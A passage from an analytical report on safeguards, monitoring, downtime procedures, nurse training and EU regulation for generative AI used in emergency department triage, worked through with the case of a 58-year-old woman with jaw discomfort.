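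The nurse's opinion can still reach the system through the note. If the nurse writes "probably dental" about the 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort, the model may well produce the same assessment. A department could reduce this influence by sending the patient's own words and vital signs without the nurse's impression. Missing information is harder to fix, because any system that works from the nurse's notes depends on the nurse's questions. If the nurse never asked whether the discomfort began on the stairs, the note can't include the answer.

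### Six safeguards

No published trial appears to have tested any of the following safeguards at a triage desk that uses generative AI. Interviews or proposals indirectly support some of them, and the rest are reasonable responses to the ways the system can fail.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vital-sign rules outside the model | Low suggestions for patients with abnormal readings, even after a model update | Dangerous complaints with normal readings | Reasoning from the triage scale |
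| The system may raise urgency but not lower it alone | Suggestions that are too low | Patients whom nurse and system both underestimate | Reasoning, with costs estimated from Hong Kong data |
| A time limit | Missing and late answers | Wrong answers that arrive on time | Reasoning |
| Display of the inputs used | Mixed-up records and missing facts | Poor judgement based on correct facts | Interviews with clinicians |
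| A set route for disagreements | Wrong levels that somebody questions | Wrong levels that nobody questions | A proposal and a survey |
| Repeat assessment of waiting patients | Wrong levels from any source, and patients who get worse | Patients who leave or collapse between checks | Reasoning |

**Fixed rules**, in ordinary code or on a printed card, can check a patient's readings against the danger-zone limits. An update to the model can't change these rules. As in the Emergency Severity Index, they should only prompt the nurse to reconsider the level. The check takes a few seconds and produces some unnecessary prompts for patients who are merely anxious or in pain.

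A fixed rule about complaints might help the woman with the jaw discomfort, though vital-sign rules would not. For example, the department could give an ECG within ten minutes to every patient over 50 with unexplained discomfort between the jaw and the navel. This would extend the protocol that seemed to protect heart attack patients in California. Many people with toothache or indigestion would get ECGs as a result. A normal ECG doesn't rule out a heart attack, so it should never be a reason to lower a patient's triage level.

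If nurses wait for the system, the department needs to set a time limit. Suppose the limit is 20 seconds and everyone stops using the system after three late answers in a row. The department then loses one minute in total, rather than two minutes per patient as in the earlier example of a slow system. But a good suggestion will sometimes arrive too late to help.

When the nurse triages first, nobody waits. But if the system normally stays silent when it agrees, the nurse can't tell a broken system from one that agrees with every decision. The screen should therefore mark each patient as "checked" or "not checked".

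**Display of inputs.** The screen should show whose record the system used, when staff took each reading and which facts were missing. This is especially important when software collects the readings. For instance, the triage system in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* could take vital signs from the hospital's information system, so a nurse might never have typed them in.

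Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, had fewer concerns about AI summaries than about AI recommendations. One surgical resident pointed out that a summary can still emphasise the wrong fact. Plain, timestamped readings are safer than a paragraph of prose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) suggests showing the most direct information first and letting users open the rest, which would suit a nurse with only a few minutes per patient. Reading the inputs might still take ten seconds each time.

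When the nurse and the software disagree, the simplest rule is to keep the more urgent level until a second clinician has looked at the patient. The department should name that clinician for every shift, choosing a senior nurse or, if none is free, a doctor. Otherwise, staff may give in to the software. A resident interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* said she might be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency, because she would assume its developers had trained it on the best standard. In the Shanghai survey, nurses who felt safe questioning and overriding the system viewed it more favourably, but the survey did not measure whether they overrode it.

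The second clinician should decide whether the patient is at high risk, rather than choose a level between the nurse's and the AI's. In the sepsis study, clinicians often moved their plan part of the way towards the AI's advice. That can be sensible when choosing a drug dose. But at triage, if the nurse thinks level 2 and the system proposes level 4, the patient could easily end up at level 3, which would leave a woman with a heart attack in the waiting room.

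**Repeat assessment** is the only one of the six that can catch a mistake shared by the nurse and the system when the patient's readings are normal. It also takes the most nursing time. If 20 people are waiting and each check takes two minutes, an hourly round takes 40 minutes. Checking only the 12 at level 3 would take 24 minutes. The nurse should ask about symptoms again as well as repeat the vital signs, since the woman's heart rate might still be 96 an hour later.

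### How many more patients would become urgent?

A system that can only raise urgency will put more patients in levels 1 and 2. The number of extra patients is

$$\text{extra} = Lf + Ms$$

where *L* is the number of less urgent patients whom the nurse has correctly placed in levels 3 to 5, *f* is the share of less urgent patients whom the system wrongly puts in levels 1 or 2, *M* is the number of urgent patients the nurse has missed, and *s* is the share of urgent patients the system recognises.

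Suppose 20 of every 100 arrivals belong in levels 1 or 2. The nurse recognises 17 and misses three. Of the other 80, the nurse wrongly puts four in levels 1 or 2 and correctly puts 76 in levels 3 to 5. The nurse's own decisions therefore put 21 patients in levels 1 or 2.

The precision and recall reported by Wong and Wong imply values for the system. Of 190 patients who did not belong in levels 1 or 2, the version with retrieval wrongly put 13 there, and the version without retrieval put 40 there. They recognised 43 and 46 of the 46 urgent patients respectively. If the system's errors are independent of the nurse's, the results per 100 arrivals are:

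| System | Missed patients caught | Unnecessary raises | Total extra | High-urgency patients in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8 | 29 |
| Without retrieval | 3.0 | 16.0 | 19 | 40 |

Both systems catch nearly all of the nurse's misses, but the second almost doubles the number of high-urgency patients. In a department with 150 patients a day, the first would add 12 high-urgency patients a day and the second about 28. If its levels took effect automatically, the second system could easily delay the sickest patients by filling the front of the queue.

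The assumption of independent errors is probably too optimistic. If the version with retrieval caught only half of the patients the nurse had missed, it would find 1.5 of them instead of 2.8, with nearly the same number of unnecessary raises. But some of the "unnecessary" raises may be useful. All 56 patients whom the version with retrieval put in levels 1 and 2 needed hospital admission or substantial treatment, or worse, though this was a fairly low standard that more than half of the patients in the study met.

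Letting a senior nurse review each raise would remove some of the unnecessary ones. The rule's other drawback is that the system can do little about the nurse's own over-triage, because lowering a level always requires a second clinician. The trade-off is reasonable, but it would disappoint a hospital hoping for a shorter queue.

### Which tasks should a department delegate?

Pan and colleagues offer a more general way to decide how much checking an AI task needs. They suggest four verification triggers, or reasons to check more carefully: how much harm a mistake could do, how urgent and irreversible the next step is, how much uncertainty or disagreement there is, and whether bias could affect the result. A low-risk, reversible task needs a brief check. Tasks with more serious triggers call for independent reasoning by the clinician, a signed statement or a second review.

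Pan and colleagues also sort tasks into four tiers according to what the AI may do.

| Tier | What the AI may do | Their example | A triage equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provide information or options only | Withholding urgent care | Lowering a patient's level |
| 1 | Draft, summarise or retrieve | Summarising past results | Listing the woman's medicines |
| 2 | Suggest, with explicit acceptance by a clinician | Preliminary diagnoses | Proposing a more urgent level |
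| 3 | Take or support routine steps within set rules | Triage support for stable outpatient referrals | None for a new emergency patient |

The last column applies Pan and colleagues' criteria to emergency triage, which they do not assign a fixed tier. Their tier 3 example involves a stable outpatient with a referral letter, who is very different from someone who has just walked in with jaw discomfort, so it does not show that emergency triage is safe to delegate. They also say that a task should move to a more restrictive tier when the patient is unstable or the information is incomplete, as it nearly always is at triage.

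The framework is less helpful for choosing which emergency patients need extra checks, because the first two triggers apply to almost anyone who might be at level 2. A mandatory second review each time would stop the queue. Tier 1 may also be too lenient for summaries, since Pan and colleagues reserve it for output that clinicians can readily verify, and clinicians can't readily check a summary for omissions.

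Pan and colleagues describe the framework as a proposal without prospective evidence. They warn that applying the safeguards too broadly could cause delays and alert fatigue. For urgent cases, they suggest acting immediately and reviewing later.

For important decisions, including triage priorities, they suggest that staff tell patients about the AI and let them decline it where appropriate. As a useful side effect, a department that allows this needs a working route for unaided triage every day, not only during an outage.

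### Starting the system and watching it

Wong and Wong recommend starting with a silent trial, in which the system analyses real patients but nobody sees its output. This shows how often the system would have raised an alert, how often the alert would have been late, and whether errors are more common for particular groups of patients. They then recommend small pilots of the alerts, with checks for automation bias, alert fatigue and delays.

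The trial has to be long enough to find errors among urgent patients. Suppose the system under-triages about 15% of level 2 patients, and the department wants to know that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. It needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.03^2} \approx 544$$

level 2 patients, or about 18 days' worth at 30 a day. Senior clinicians would have to determine the right levels, without knowing what the system had proposed. A silent trial can't show how nurses will react to the advice, but it is also the department's last chance to measure their triage before they see any.

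After launch, somebody has to check for gradual changes. The most direct way is to run the same set of test cases every morning and after every update. Staff can also count alerts, which doesn't require an expert to decide who was right. If the system normally raises 8 alerts per 100 patients, a department with 150 patients a day should expect 12 alerts a day, and chance alone will rarely push the count below 2 or above 22.

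If the link to the triage guidelines and past cases failed without an error message, the Hong Kong system would behave more like the version without retrieval. Alerts would rise to about 28 a day, which the department could notice on the first day. A fall from 12 alerts a day to 6 would stay within the normal daily range, but the weekly total would be noticeably lower, at about 42 instead of 84. Changes that cancel each other out don't show up in alert counts, so the test cases are still needed. Pan and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass the system and how much of a burden they find it.

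Before the AI system goes live, the department should name the people who can switch it off. The charge nurse on each shift is the obvious choice, because a fault may appear at any hour. This nurse should not need permission from a manager or the supplier. Some switch-offs will be unnecessary, but they do little harm if nurses triage first and the AI then checks their decisions, since triage continues without the check. If nurses instead start from the AI's suggestion, switching it off slows every nurse at once, so a charge nurse may hesitate for too long.

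### Downtime and restart

A downtime procedure has to work for someone who has never met the fault before. No trial has compared versions of it for generative triage systems. A sensible procedure would have these steps:

1. The charge nurse declares the system down, notes the time and tells everyone at triage.
2. Staff hide the system's output on every screen so that nobody relies on an old suggestion.
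3. A second triage-trained nurse comes to the desk if the roster assumed that the system would save time.
4. The nurses use the printed scale, take vital signs directly and ask patients about their medicines. If the patient record is also down, they write on paper forms kept at the desk.
5. The fixed rules for vital signs and ECGs continue from a printed card.
6. A nurse reassesses the patients already waiting, starting with those who have a worrying complaint and a level of 3 or lower urgency.
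7. If the queue for triage passes an agreed length, the charge nurse calls for more staff or asks the hospital to divert ambulances.

Staff know when the fault began if the system stopped completely. If it was giving plausible wrong answers, the fault may be hours or days old, so the review has to go back to the last time the system passed its test cases. That is at most a day and about 150 patients if the system is tested every morning, but it could be more than 1,000 patients if it is tested weekly.

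Two people, including one from the clinical staff, should approve the restart. The system first has to pass its test cases again, and should then run silently for a few hours on current patients. Meanwhile, a senior nurse reviews everyone triaged during the fault. The nurse starts with patients still in the waiting room, then moves on to those who left without seeing a clinician and those who went home, since some of them may need a phone call.

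Once the system is working again, staff can also run the notes from the outage through it. It should only be able to flag patients who may need more urgent care. Staff would have to type in any paper notes, but the system could find a patient whose urgency an overloaded nurse underestimated.

### The same patient on three evenings

The table shows the 58-year-old woman's triage in a nurse-first workflow on the three evenings. The nurse suspects a dental problem and records level 3 each time, which keeps the comparison fair.

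| Step | Normal evening | Outage | Plausible wrong level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's decision | Level 3 | Level 3, from the printed scale | Level 3 |
| Vital-sign rules | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Complaint rule | ECG within ten minutes | ECG within ten minutes, from the printed card | ECG within ten minutes |
| System's answer | Level 2, because jaw discomfort with nausea may be cardiac | None, and the screen shows "not checked" | Level 4, "probable dental infection" |
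| Level after the check | Level 2 until a senior nurse has seen her | Level 3 | Level 3, because the system can't lower it |
| If the ECG is abnormal | A doctor sees her at once | Level 2, and a doctor sees her at once | Level 2, and a doctor sees her at once |
| If the ECG is normal | The senior nurse asks about exertion and keeps her at level 2 | She waits until a nurse reassesses her within the hour | She waits until a nurse reassesses her within the hour |
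| At reassessment | A nurse checks her if she is still waiting | She mentions the stairs and moves to level 2 | She mentions the stairs and moves to level 2 |

The system helps the patient only on the first evening. On the other two, the ECG rule and the second look have to correct the nurse's mistake. The system's incorrect suggestion of level 4 does no additional harm because the nurse never sees it. If the workflow had shown the suggestion first, the nurse might have accepted it, and the patient could have waited even longer.

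She isn't completely safe in any column. If her ECG is normal, her discomfort has eased by the time a nurse returns, and nobody asks about the stairs, she could stay at level 3 on the second and third evenings. The workflow makes this less likely but still depends on a nurse who knows what to ask.

### Do the checks use up the time saved?

One triage nurse interviewed by Mao and colleagues said that quick suggestions shortened her decisions. When the nurse decides first, most of that time saving disappears. The system can then save time only on other work, such as finding old notes or drafting new ones.

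Suppose this other work saves two minutes per patient, or 200 minutes per 100 arrivals. Assume also that reading the inputs takes ten seconds per patient, each alert takes a senior nurse three minutes, and 60 of the 100 patients wait long enough to need one reassessment, which takes two minutes.

| Minutes per 100 arrivals | System with retrieval | System without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the inputs | 17 | 17 |
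| Reviewing alerts | 24 | 57 |
| Repeat assessments | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 161 | 194 |
| Left from the 200 minutes saved | 39 | 6 |

On these assumptions, the objection is largely right. A hospital that bought the system to remove a triage nurse would save very little nursing time, and none during an outage. But waiting patients need repeat assessments whether or not a department uses AI. If the department already does them, the remaining checks take 41 minutes with the better system and 74 with the other.

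A system that only checks the nurse's level saves no time, so a hospital has to judge it as a safety measure. In this example, the version with retrieval takes 24 minutes of a senior nurse's time to find 2.8 missed patients, or about nine minutes per patient. The version without retrieval takes 19 minutes per patient. Either might be worth using, provided the senior nurse has the time and recognises the missed patient when the alert arrives.

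## How can a department keep and test unaided skill?

The nurse-first order gives nurses constant practice at unaided triage. But practice without correction can reinforce bad habits, and a department needs to know before an outage whether its nurses can triage without the system. Training clearly improves nurses' scores on triage tests, but nobody appears to have tested what keeps nurses accurate through years of work with a generative system. A department therefore has to borrow methods from elsewhere and measure the results itself.

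### What training achieves, and for how long

Pontisidis, Bellali and colleagues (2024) gave 117 Greek nurses a five-hour online course, with three hours of theory and two of practice on 40 written cases (*Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*). Bahlibi, Tesfamariam and colleagues (2022) trained 31 emergency nurses in Eritrea for 18 hours over five days (*Effect of triage training on the knowledge application and practice improvement*). Both teams tested their nurses before the course, just after it and three months later.

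| Average correct answers | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pontisidis and colleagues, eight ESI cases | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Pontisidis and colleagues, eight Australasian-scale cases | 4.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Bahlibi and colleagues, 16 knowledge questions | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9.4 |

The nurses lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their gain within three months. Pontisidis and colleagues recommend a refresher every six to twelve months, which is sensible, but they did not follow any of the nurses for that long.

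Neither study had a control group, and Bahlibi and colleagues used the same cases in all three tests, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the cases. About half of the Greek nurses had never worked in an emergency department, and on average they got only 39% of the ESI cases right at the start. They were learning a scale, but a department with a generative system mostly needs its nurses to keep a skill they already have. Pontisidis and colleagues cite another study in which ESI accuracy rose only from 78% to 80% after training, which could be chance. Experienced nurses will probably gain less from a course than beginners do.

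Nurses' total scores can also improve while their results for the sickest patients get worse. In Eritrea, 94% of the nurses gave top priority to a patient with severe breathing difficulty and low blood pressure before the training, but only 74% did three months after it. In Greece, the share of nurses who over-triaged on the ESI cases fell from 56% to 28%, then rose to 74%, when 86% of the nurses were also still under-triaging.

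Higher scores don't guarantee better work with patients either. Bahlibi and colleagues watched 15 of their nurses at work for at least two hours each, before the training and three months after it. The median practice score rose from 6 to 8, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.053), but with so few nurses, a real improvement could easily be missed. After the training, 13 of the 15 documented their triage, which none had done before, but fewer took the patient's pulse.

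Skill in simple methods may last longer. In *Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention*, firefighters spent an hour learning a sorting method for mass casualties and showed no significant loss after six months. However, 41% did not take the final test, and those who had forgotten the most may have been the least willing to return. The evidence on refresher training is mixed. According to *A review of triage accuracy and future direction*, the study with the highest triage accuracy included it, but another found no significant difference in departments that offered it.

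### Telling nurses what happened to their patients

Two audits report larger improvements in everyday work. In *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale*, the share of patients given the correct category rose from 73.8% to 90.6% after staff education and changes to the department's procedures. *Evaluation and Enhancement of Triaging Services Through Quality Improvement Tools* (Majeed, Alkubaisi and colleagues, 2023) reports that primary care nurses in Qatar used the emergency category correctly 63% of the time before an improvement programme and 90% a year later, while over-triage fell from 37% to 10%.

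The Qatari figures add up to 100% both times, so the audit apparently examined only patients whom a nurse had labelled as emergencies. It would have missed emergency patients whom a nurse had told to wait. A department needs to review patients placed in levels 3 to 5 who turned out to be seriously ill.

A senior nurse could list these patients every week and discuss each one with the nurse who did the triage. If two patients a day need critical care and nurses under-triage a third of them, as in California, that is about five conversations a week, or a little over an hour at 15 minutes each. The nurse who gave level 3 to the 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort would then learn that the patient had a heart attack. Neither audit tested this kind of feedback on its own. Nurses who hear only about missed emergencies may start to put everyone in level 2, so the list should also include some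 patients who waited safely.

### Working without the system

Emergency nurses interviewed for *Strategies to Enhance Knowledge and Practical Skills of Triage amongst Nurses*, a South African study, argued that triage training should be a prerequisite for working in the department. A department with a generative system could go further and require nurses to qualify in unaided triage before they see the system's suggestions. This is the most direct protection against never-skilling. It is less clear what the qualification should cover. Yu, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Competency of triage nurse in the emergency department*, were still planning a review of the competencies a triage nurse needs.

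A reasonable qualification would combine a course, a test on written cases and some supervised shifts. In six 12-hour shifts, a new nurse would see about 36 level 2 patients, assuming six per shift, as in earlier examples. Supervising them would take 72 hours of an experienced nurse's time.

Qualified nurses could work without the system at regular intervals. The evidence for this is indirect. Experienced doctors in the Japanese colonoscopy study kept doing unaided examinations throughout and did not get worse at them. Suppose each of a department's 40 triage nurses works one four-hour session without the system every three months, with an extra nurse present for safety. This would require 640 extra nurse hours a year, or about a third of a full-time job. Each triage nurse would see about two level 2 patients per session, or eight a year, compared with 18 a week in the nurse-first order.

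Occasional sessions are therefore a poor substitute for the nurse-first order. They are more useful for finding out how nurses triage when the system won't check their decisions. A nurse may decide less carefully when she knows the system will check her triage level within a minute.

Written cases are a quicker way to practise rare emergencies. A nurse who spends two minutes on each can work through 40 urgent cases in 80 minutes, as many as she would see in 20 of those sessions. But written cases have the same limits as the simulated conversations used to test models. An actor playing a patient can test whether the nurse asks the right questions, but this costs more.

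*Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies and finds that language models can draft cases about rare, dangerous conditions. It recommends expert review because the models make mistakes and may not follow local rules. Using the same model to write cases and advise on triage adds another risk. For example, if the model associates jaw pain with dental problems, its cases may teach nurses to do the same.

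Robert Wachter suggested to AAMC that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. In a quiet hour, a triage system could show a nurse an old case, have the nurse assign a triage level, and then show what happened to the patient. Clinicians should choose the cases and set the correct levels.

### Rehearsing an outage

Hospitals already practise working without electronic patient records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), guidance from the US government's health technology office, calls for staff to be "trained and tested" on downtime procedures, with an unannounced drill at least once a year and a log of every test. Yale New Haven Hospital's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* describes specialists dropping in on working units to check their readiness and train staff on the spot. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime*, guidance from a US patient-safety organisation, recommends that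 every clinician take part and that drills be held at different times and places.

Few studies of these drills measure clinical decisions. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at a South Korean hospital in which 60 staff guided seven virtual outpatients from registration to payment, completing all seven cases. The "readiness score" of 80% came from a checklist that mostly covered whether the software worked, and nobody tested what the staff remembered later. The drill took about 80 hours of staff time, compared with 150 for the previous year's conventional exercise. A nursing project presented by the American Nursing Informatics Association measured how often staff used a checklist and how satisfied they were. A department could do well on all of these measures even if its nurses under-triaged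 heart attack patients to level 3.

A triage drill should include a second opinion on each patient. The charge nurse switches off the AI suggestions without warning, the triage nurses work from the printed scale, and a senior nurse independently assigns each arriving patient a triage level. The department can then measure under-triage, the time per patient and the length of the queue. Some drills should remove only the AI, and others should also remove the patient record, because the two kinds of drill test different skills.

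Planned maintenance lets staff practise with little extra effort. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes an announced 90-minute shutdown at two in the morning, with 32 patients in the emergency room. This is an easy test, because staff had time to prepare and nights are often quieter. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* covers three Swedish departments during a planned update, which shows that departments can collect workload data during such a period.

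None of these drills prepares nurses for an unnoticed error. *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of something close to it. Twenty intensive-care nurses each looked after three patients, played by actors, whose monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure. The patients said they felt fine. No nurse rejected the readings while the alarms came from one patient after another. Once all six monitors on the ward sounded at once, 12 of the 20 concluded that the equipment was wrong. Of the other eight, four gave up in uncertainty, and four continued with treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

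The nurses who caught the fault talked to their patients more and made more use of manual equipment. That is encouraging for triage, where talking to the patient is most of the job. But six simultaneous alarms are a strong hint, and a single wrong triage level comes with no hint at all. (On the other hand, nurses have better reasons to trust a blood-pressure monitor than a language model.)

A similar triage drill could use an actor as the woman with jaw discomfort and a planted suggestion of "dental pain, level 4". Staff should never plant a wrong suggestion for a real patient. Actors can arrive unannounced during a working shift. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes such drills at 41 New York health centres, where staff correctly screened 49 of 50 actors who pretended to have flu or measles. Jaw discomfort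 would be a harder test. The charge nurse has to know about the actor so that the actor doesn't take a bed from a patient who needs it.

### How to measure unaided triage

The easiest measure is the triage level a nurse records before the AI's suggestion appears. The software should lock this level so nobody can change it afterwards. It counts as unaided only if the system has not already helped in another way, such as by summarising the record or prompting a question. The department also needs somebody to decide which levels were right.

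Written cases with answers from an expert panel allow a fairer comparison between nurses, because everyone gets the same patients. But experts disagree, as the senior physicians in Lille did. Removing every disputed case would make the answers more reliable, but it would also remove the cases most worth testing, such as the woman with jaw discomfort. The panel can instead discuss the disputed cases and accept either of two triage levels if it still cannot agree.

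A department can also count the patients who later needed critical care but whom the nurse had assigned to level 3 or a less urgent level. This measure reflects real harm, though it has the problems of hindsight described earlier. It should use the nurse's first level, not the final one, which the system may have corrected. Even then, it can overstate the nurse's skill. If the system catches her mistake and the patient gets treatment early, the patient may never need critical care and so won't be counted.

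Agreement with the system is a poor measure of skill because it doesn't separate good judgement from obedience. Suppose the system is right for 90 of 100 patients. One nurse would be right for only 50 on her own, but she accepts every suggestion, so she agrees with the system for all 100 patients and is right for 90. Another nurse accepts 85 of the 90 right suggestions and corrects eight of the ten wrong ones. She agrees with the system for only 87 patients but is right for 93. A manager who rewards agreement would favour the first nurse, even though she would triage poorly in an outage.

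### How many patients does it take to see a decline?

Suppose nurses under-triage 10% of high-urgency patients, meaning those who belong in levels 1 or 2, and the department wants to detect a rise to 15%. It compares a period before the change with one after it. With $p_1 = 0.10$, $p_2 = 0.15$ and their average $\bar p = 0.125$, the number of high-urgency patients it needs in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, is

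$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 690$$

To detect a gradual change in the system, the department needs more patients than in the earlier calculation, because it has to estimate the rate in both periods.

A department with 30 high-urgency patients a day will see 690 in 23 days. Some of them will have been under-triaged to levels 3 to 5, so experts would have to review all 3,450 arrivals to find them. At two minutes each, that takes 115 hours, and the other period would need the same review. Because the same nurses triage many of the patients, the results are not fully independent, and the number of patients needed is somewhat higher.

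Counting only patients who later needed critical care would save the experts' time but take much longer. Nurses in California under-triaged about 34% of such patients, and detecting a rise from 34% to 39% requires about 1,450 of them in each period. A department that sees two a day would need about two years for each period.

For a single nurse, even the easier comparison is impractical. She sees about 18 high-urgency patients a week, so each period would last almost nine months. By the time the department was confident that her triage had declined, she could have under-triaged dozens more patients.

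Individual nurses therefore need a test set with many more high-urgency cases than an ordinary shift. The table compares two 60-case tests, each of which would take about two hours. One has the department's usual mix, with 12 high-urgency cases, and the nurse is allowed to miss up to two of them. The other has 40 high-urgency cases, and she is allowed to miss up to seven.

| Share of high-urgency cases the nurse misses | Chance of passing with 12 urgent cases | Chance of passing with 40 urgent cases |
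|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 96% |
| 15% | 74% | 76% |
| 30% | 25% | 6% |

The richer test passes more of the good nurses and far fewer of the dangerous ones, in the same time. Neither test can reliably tell a nurse who misses 10% from one who misses 15%. Without the other 20 cases, a nurse could pass by giving everyone level 2. Nurses may be more alert when they know most of the cases are urgent, so the score will probably overstate how well they do on a normal shift.

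### A proposed minimum standard

This research found no established standard for unaided triage in departments with generative AI, so the following is a proposal. Every triage nurse takes the 60-case test before the system goes live, to give the department a baseline. The senior nurses and doctors then set the standard. For example, a nurse might pass by missing no more than seven of the 40 high-urgency cases, putting no level 1 patient in level 3 or lower, and over-triaging no more than eight of the other 20. These numbers are arbitrary, and a department should adjust them once it has its own results. Nurses would repeat the test every six months with new cases.

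A nurse who fails the test should take a second one before anyone draws conclusions. If all 40 nurses in a department missed 10% of urgent cases, one or two would fail each round of tests by chance. A nurse who fails again would get coaching on the kinds of patient she missed and would work beside a qualified colleague until she passes. Until then, she should keep the system's check, because removing it from the weakest nurses would put their patients at greater risk, but she should not count as the fallback on any shift.

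The department also needs a standard. Every shift should have enough qualified nurses to handle triage at the unaided pace. In the earlier staffing example, that meant two nurses rather than one. If nurses' under-triage rate before they see the AI's suggestion rises by five percentage points, managers should look for the cause and put more time into training. If too few nurses can pass, the department should stop relying on the system to reduce staffing until enough can.

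### Is it fair to the patients in a practice session?

A session without the system can harm the patients who arrive during it. In the earlier calculation from the Hong Kong data, the better system caught 2.8 missed high-urgency patients per 100 arrivals. If 40 nurses each do four sessions a year with ten patients per session, 1,600 patients will be triaged without the system, including about 45 with an error it would have caught. These patients did not choose to take a risk for people who arrive during a future outage.

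This objection would be decisive if practice meant withholding the system completely, but the system can analyse each patient in the background while the triage nurse works without seeing the results. Ten minutes later, a senior nurse who is not part of the exercise sees any warning and acts on it, though a suggestion of level 1 should reach her immediately. The 45 patients then face a delay of about ten minutes instead of an uncorrected mistake, and the triage nurse still has to decide alone.

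A second nurse who sees each patient independently is the better protection when the drill takes down the whole computer system. She can notice sweating or grey skin, which the software can't detect, but she may make the same mistake as her colleague. She also costs more because she has to see every patient, while the senior nurse only responds to warnings.

How much patients lose without the system is also uncertain, since its benefit in a working department is unproven. If trials show that it saves lives, the delay in these sessions should become shorter. Nurses' unaided skill may also benefit patients in the sessions on their other visits, because it helps nurses reject the system's wrong suggestions on ordinary days.

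Some sessions have to take place on busy evenings to test whether the department could cope with a real outage. The extra nurse should be at the desk before such a session starts. If the queue still passes an agreed length, the charge nurse should end the exercise and turn the suggestions back on.

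## What do laws and professional guidance require?

Rules on clinical software can protect patients by requiring a person who can override the system, a plan for outages, or proof that staff can still do the task unaided. The first two requirements are common. None of the European, US or English rules described here explicitly requires proof of unaided skill for AI-assisted triage, although a few nearly do.

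### When triage software is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

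The wording is clumsy because, read literally, it covers software that dispatches triage systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat that reading but give a clearer example: software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Few generative systems would prioritise patients without doing either. A system that proposes level 2 for the 58-year-old woman because jaw discomfort with nausea may be cardiac has assessed her clinically, so it is probably a medical device.

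A medical device is high-risk if it needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), EU device law requires this check for all devices except some in the lowest-risk class.

Putting a nurse in charge does not change a system's high-risk classification. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. Annex III systems can be exempt from that status if they only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already finished, and the supplier of a system that checks the triage level a nurse has assigned might try to claim this exemption. But it excludes systems that profile people, and EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of someone's health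 as profiling. The exemption also does not cover medical devices that are high-risk as products.

Software that only lists a patient's medicines has a stronger case for the exemption. However, if one component writes a summary and another uses it to propose a triage level, the Commission would assess the two as a single system. A summariser may also be a medical device by itself. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes a push towards treating note-writing tools as medical devices, although some earlier assessments excluded those that only drafted an entry for a doctor to confirm.

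### Which date applies to a triage tool that is also a medical device?

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

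It is less clear which date applies to a triage tool that meets both descriptions. Osborne Clarke believes both sets of rules would apply in parallel, in which case the earlier date would matter. The Commission's draft can be read that way, because it says such devices are "also" high-risk as products. But under the same paragraph, the Annex III route applies only where the product route does not, which favours the later date.

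| Triage tool | Date on which the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Not a medical device | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs no notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs a notified body | Probably 2 August 2028, but 2 December 2027 if both routes apply |

The draft guidelines are not binding, so a supplier would be sensible to prepare for December 2027. The position may change again. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

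Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with stricter treatment for systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore run an old triage system for years without these protections. It's unclear whether replacing the language model inside such a system would count as a significant design change.

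### What the AI Act will demand of suppliers and hospitals

The Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the supplier. It requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

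On paper, Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a strong right to override. But its aim of making users aware of automation bias is modest, since physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice. A supplier could satisfy much of the article with good instructions and a clear "reject" button, without showing that nurses reject suggestions when they should.

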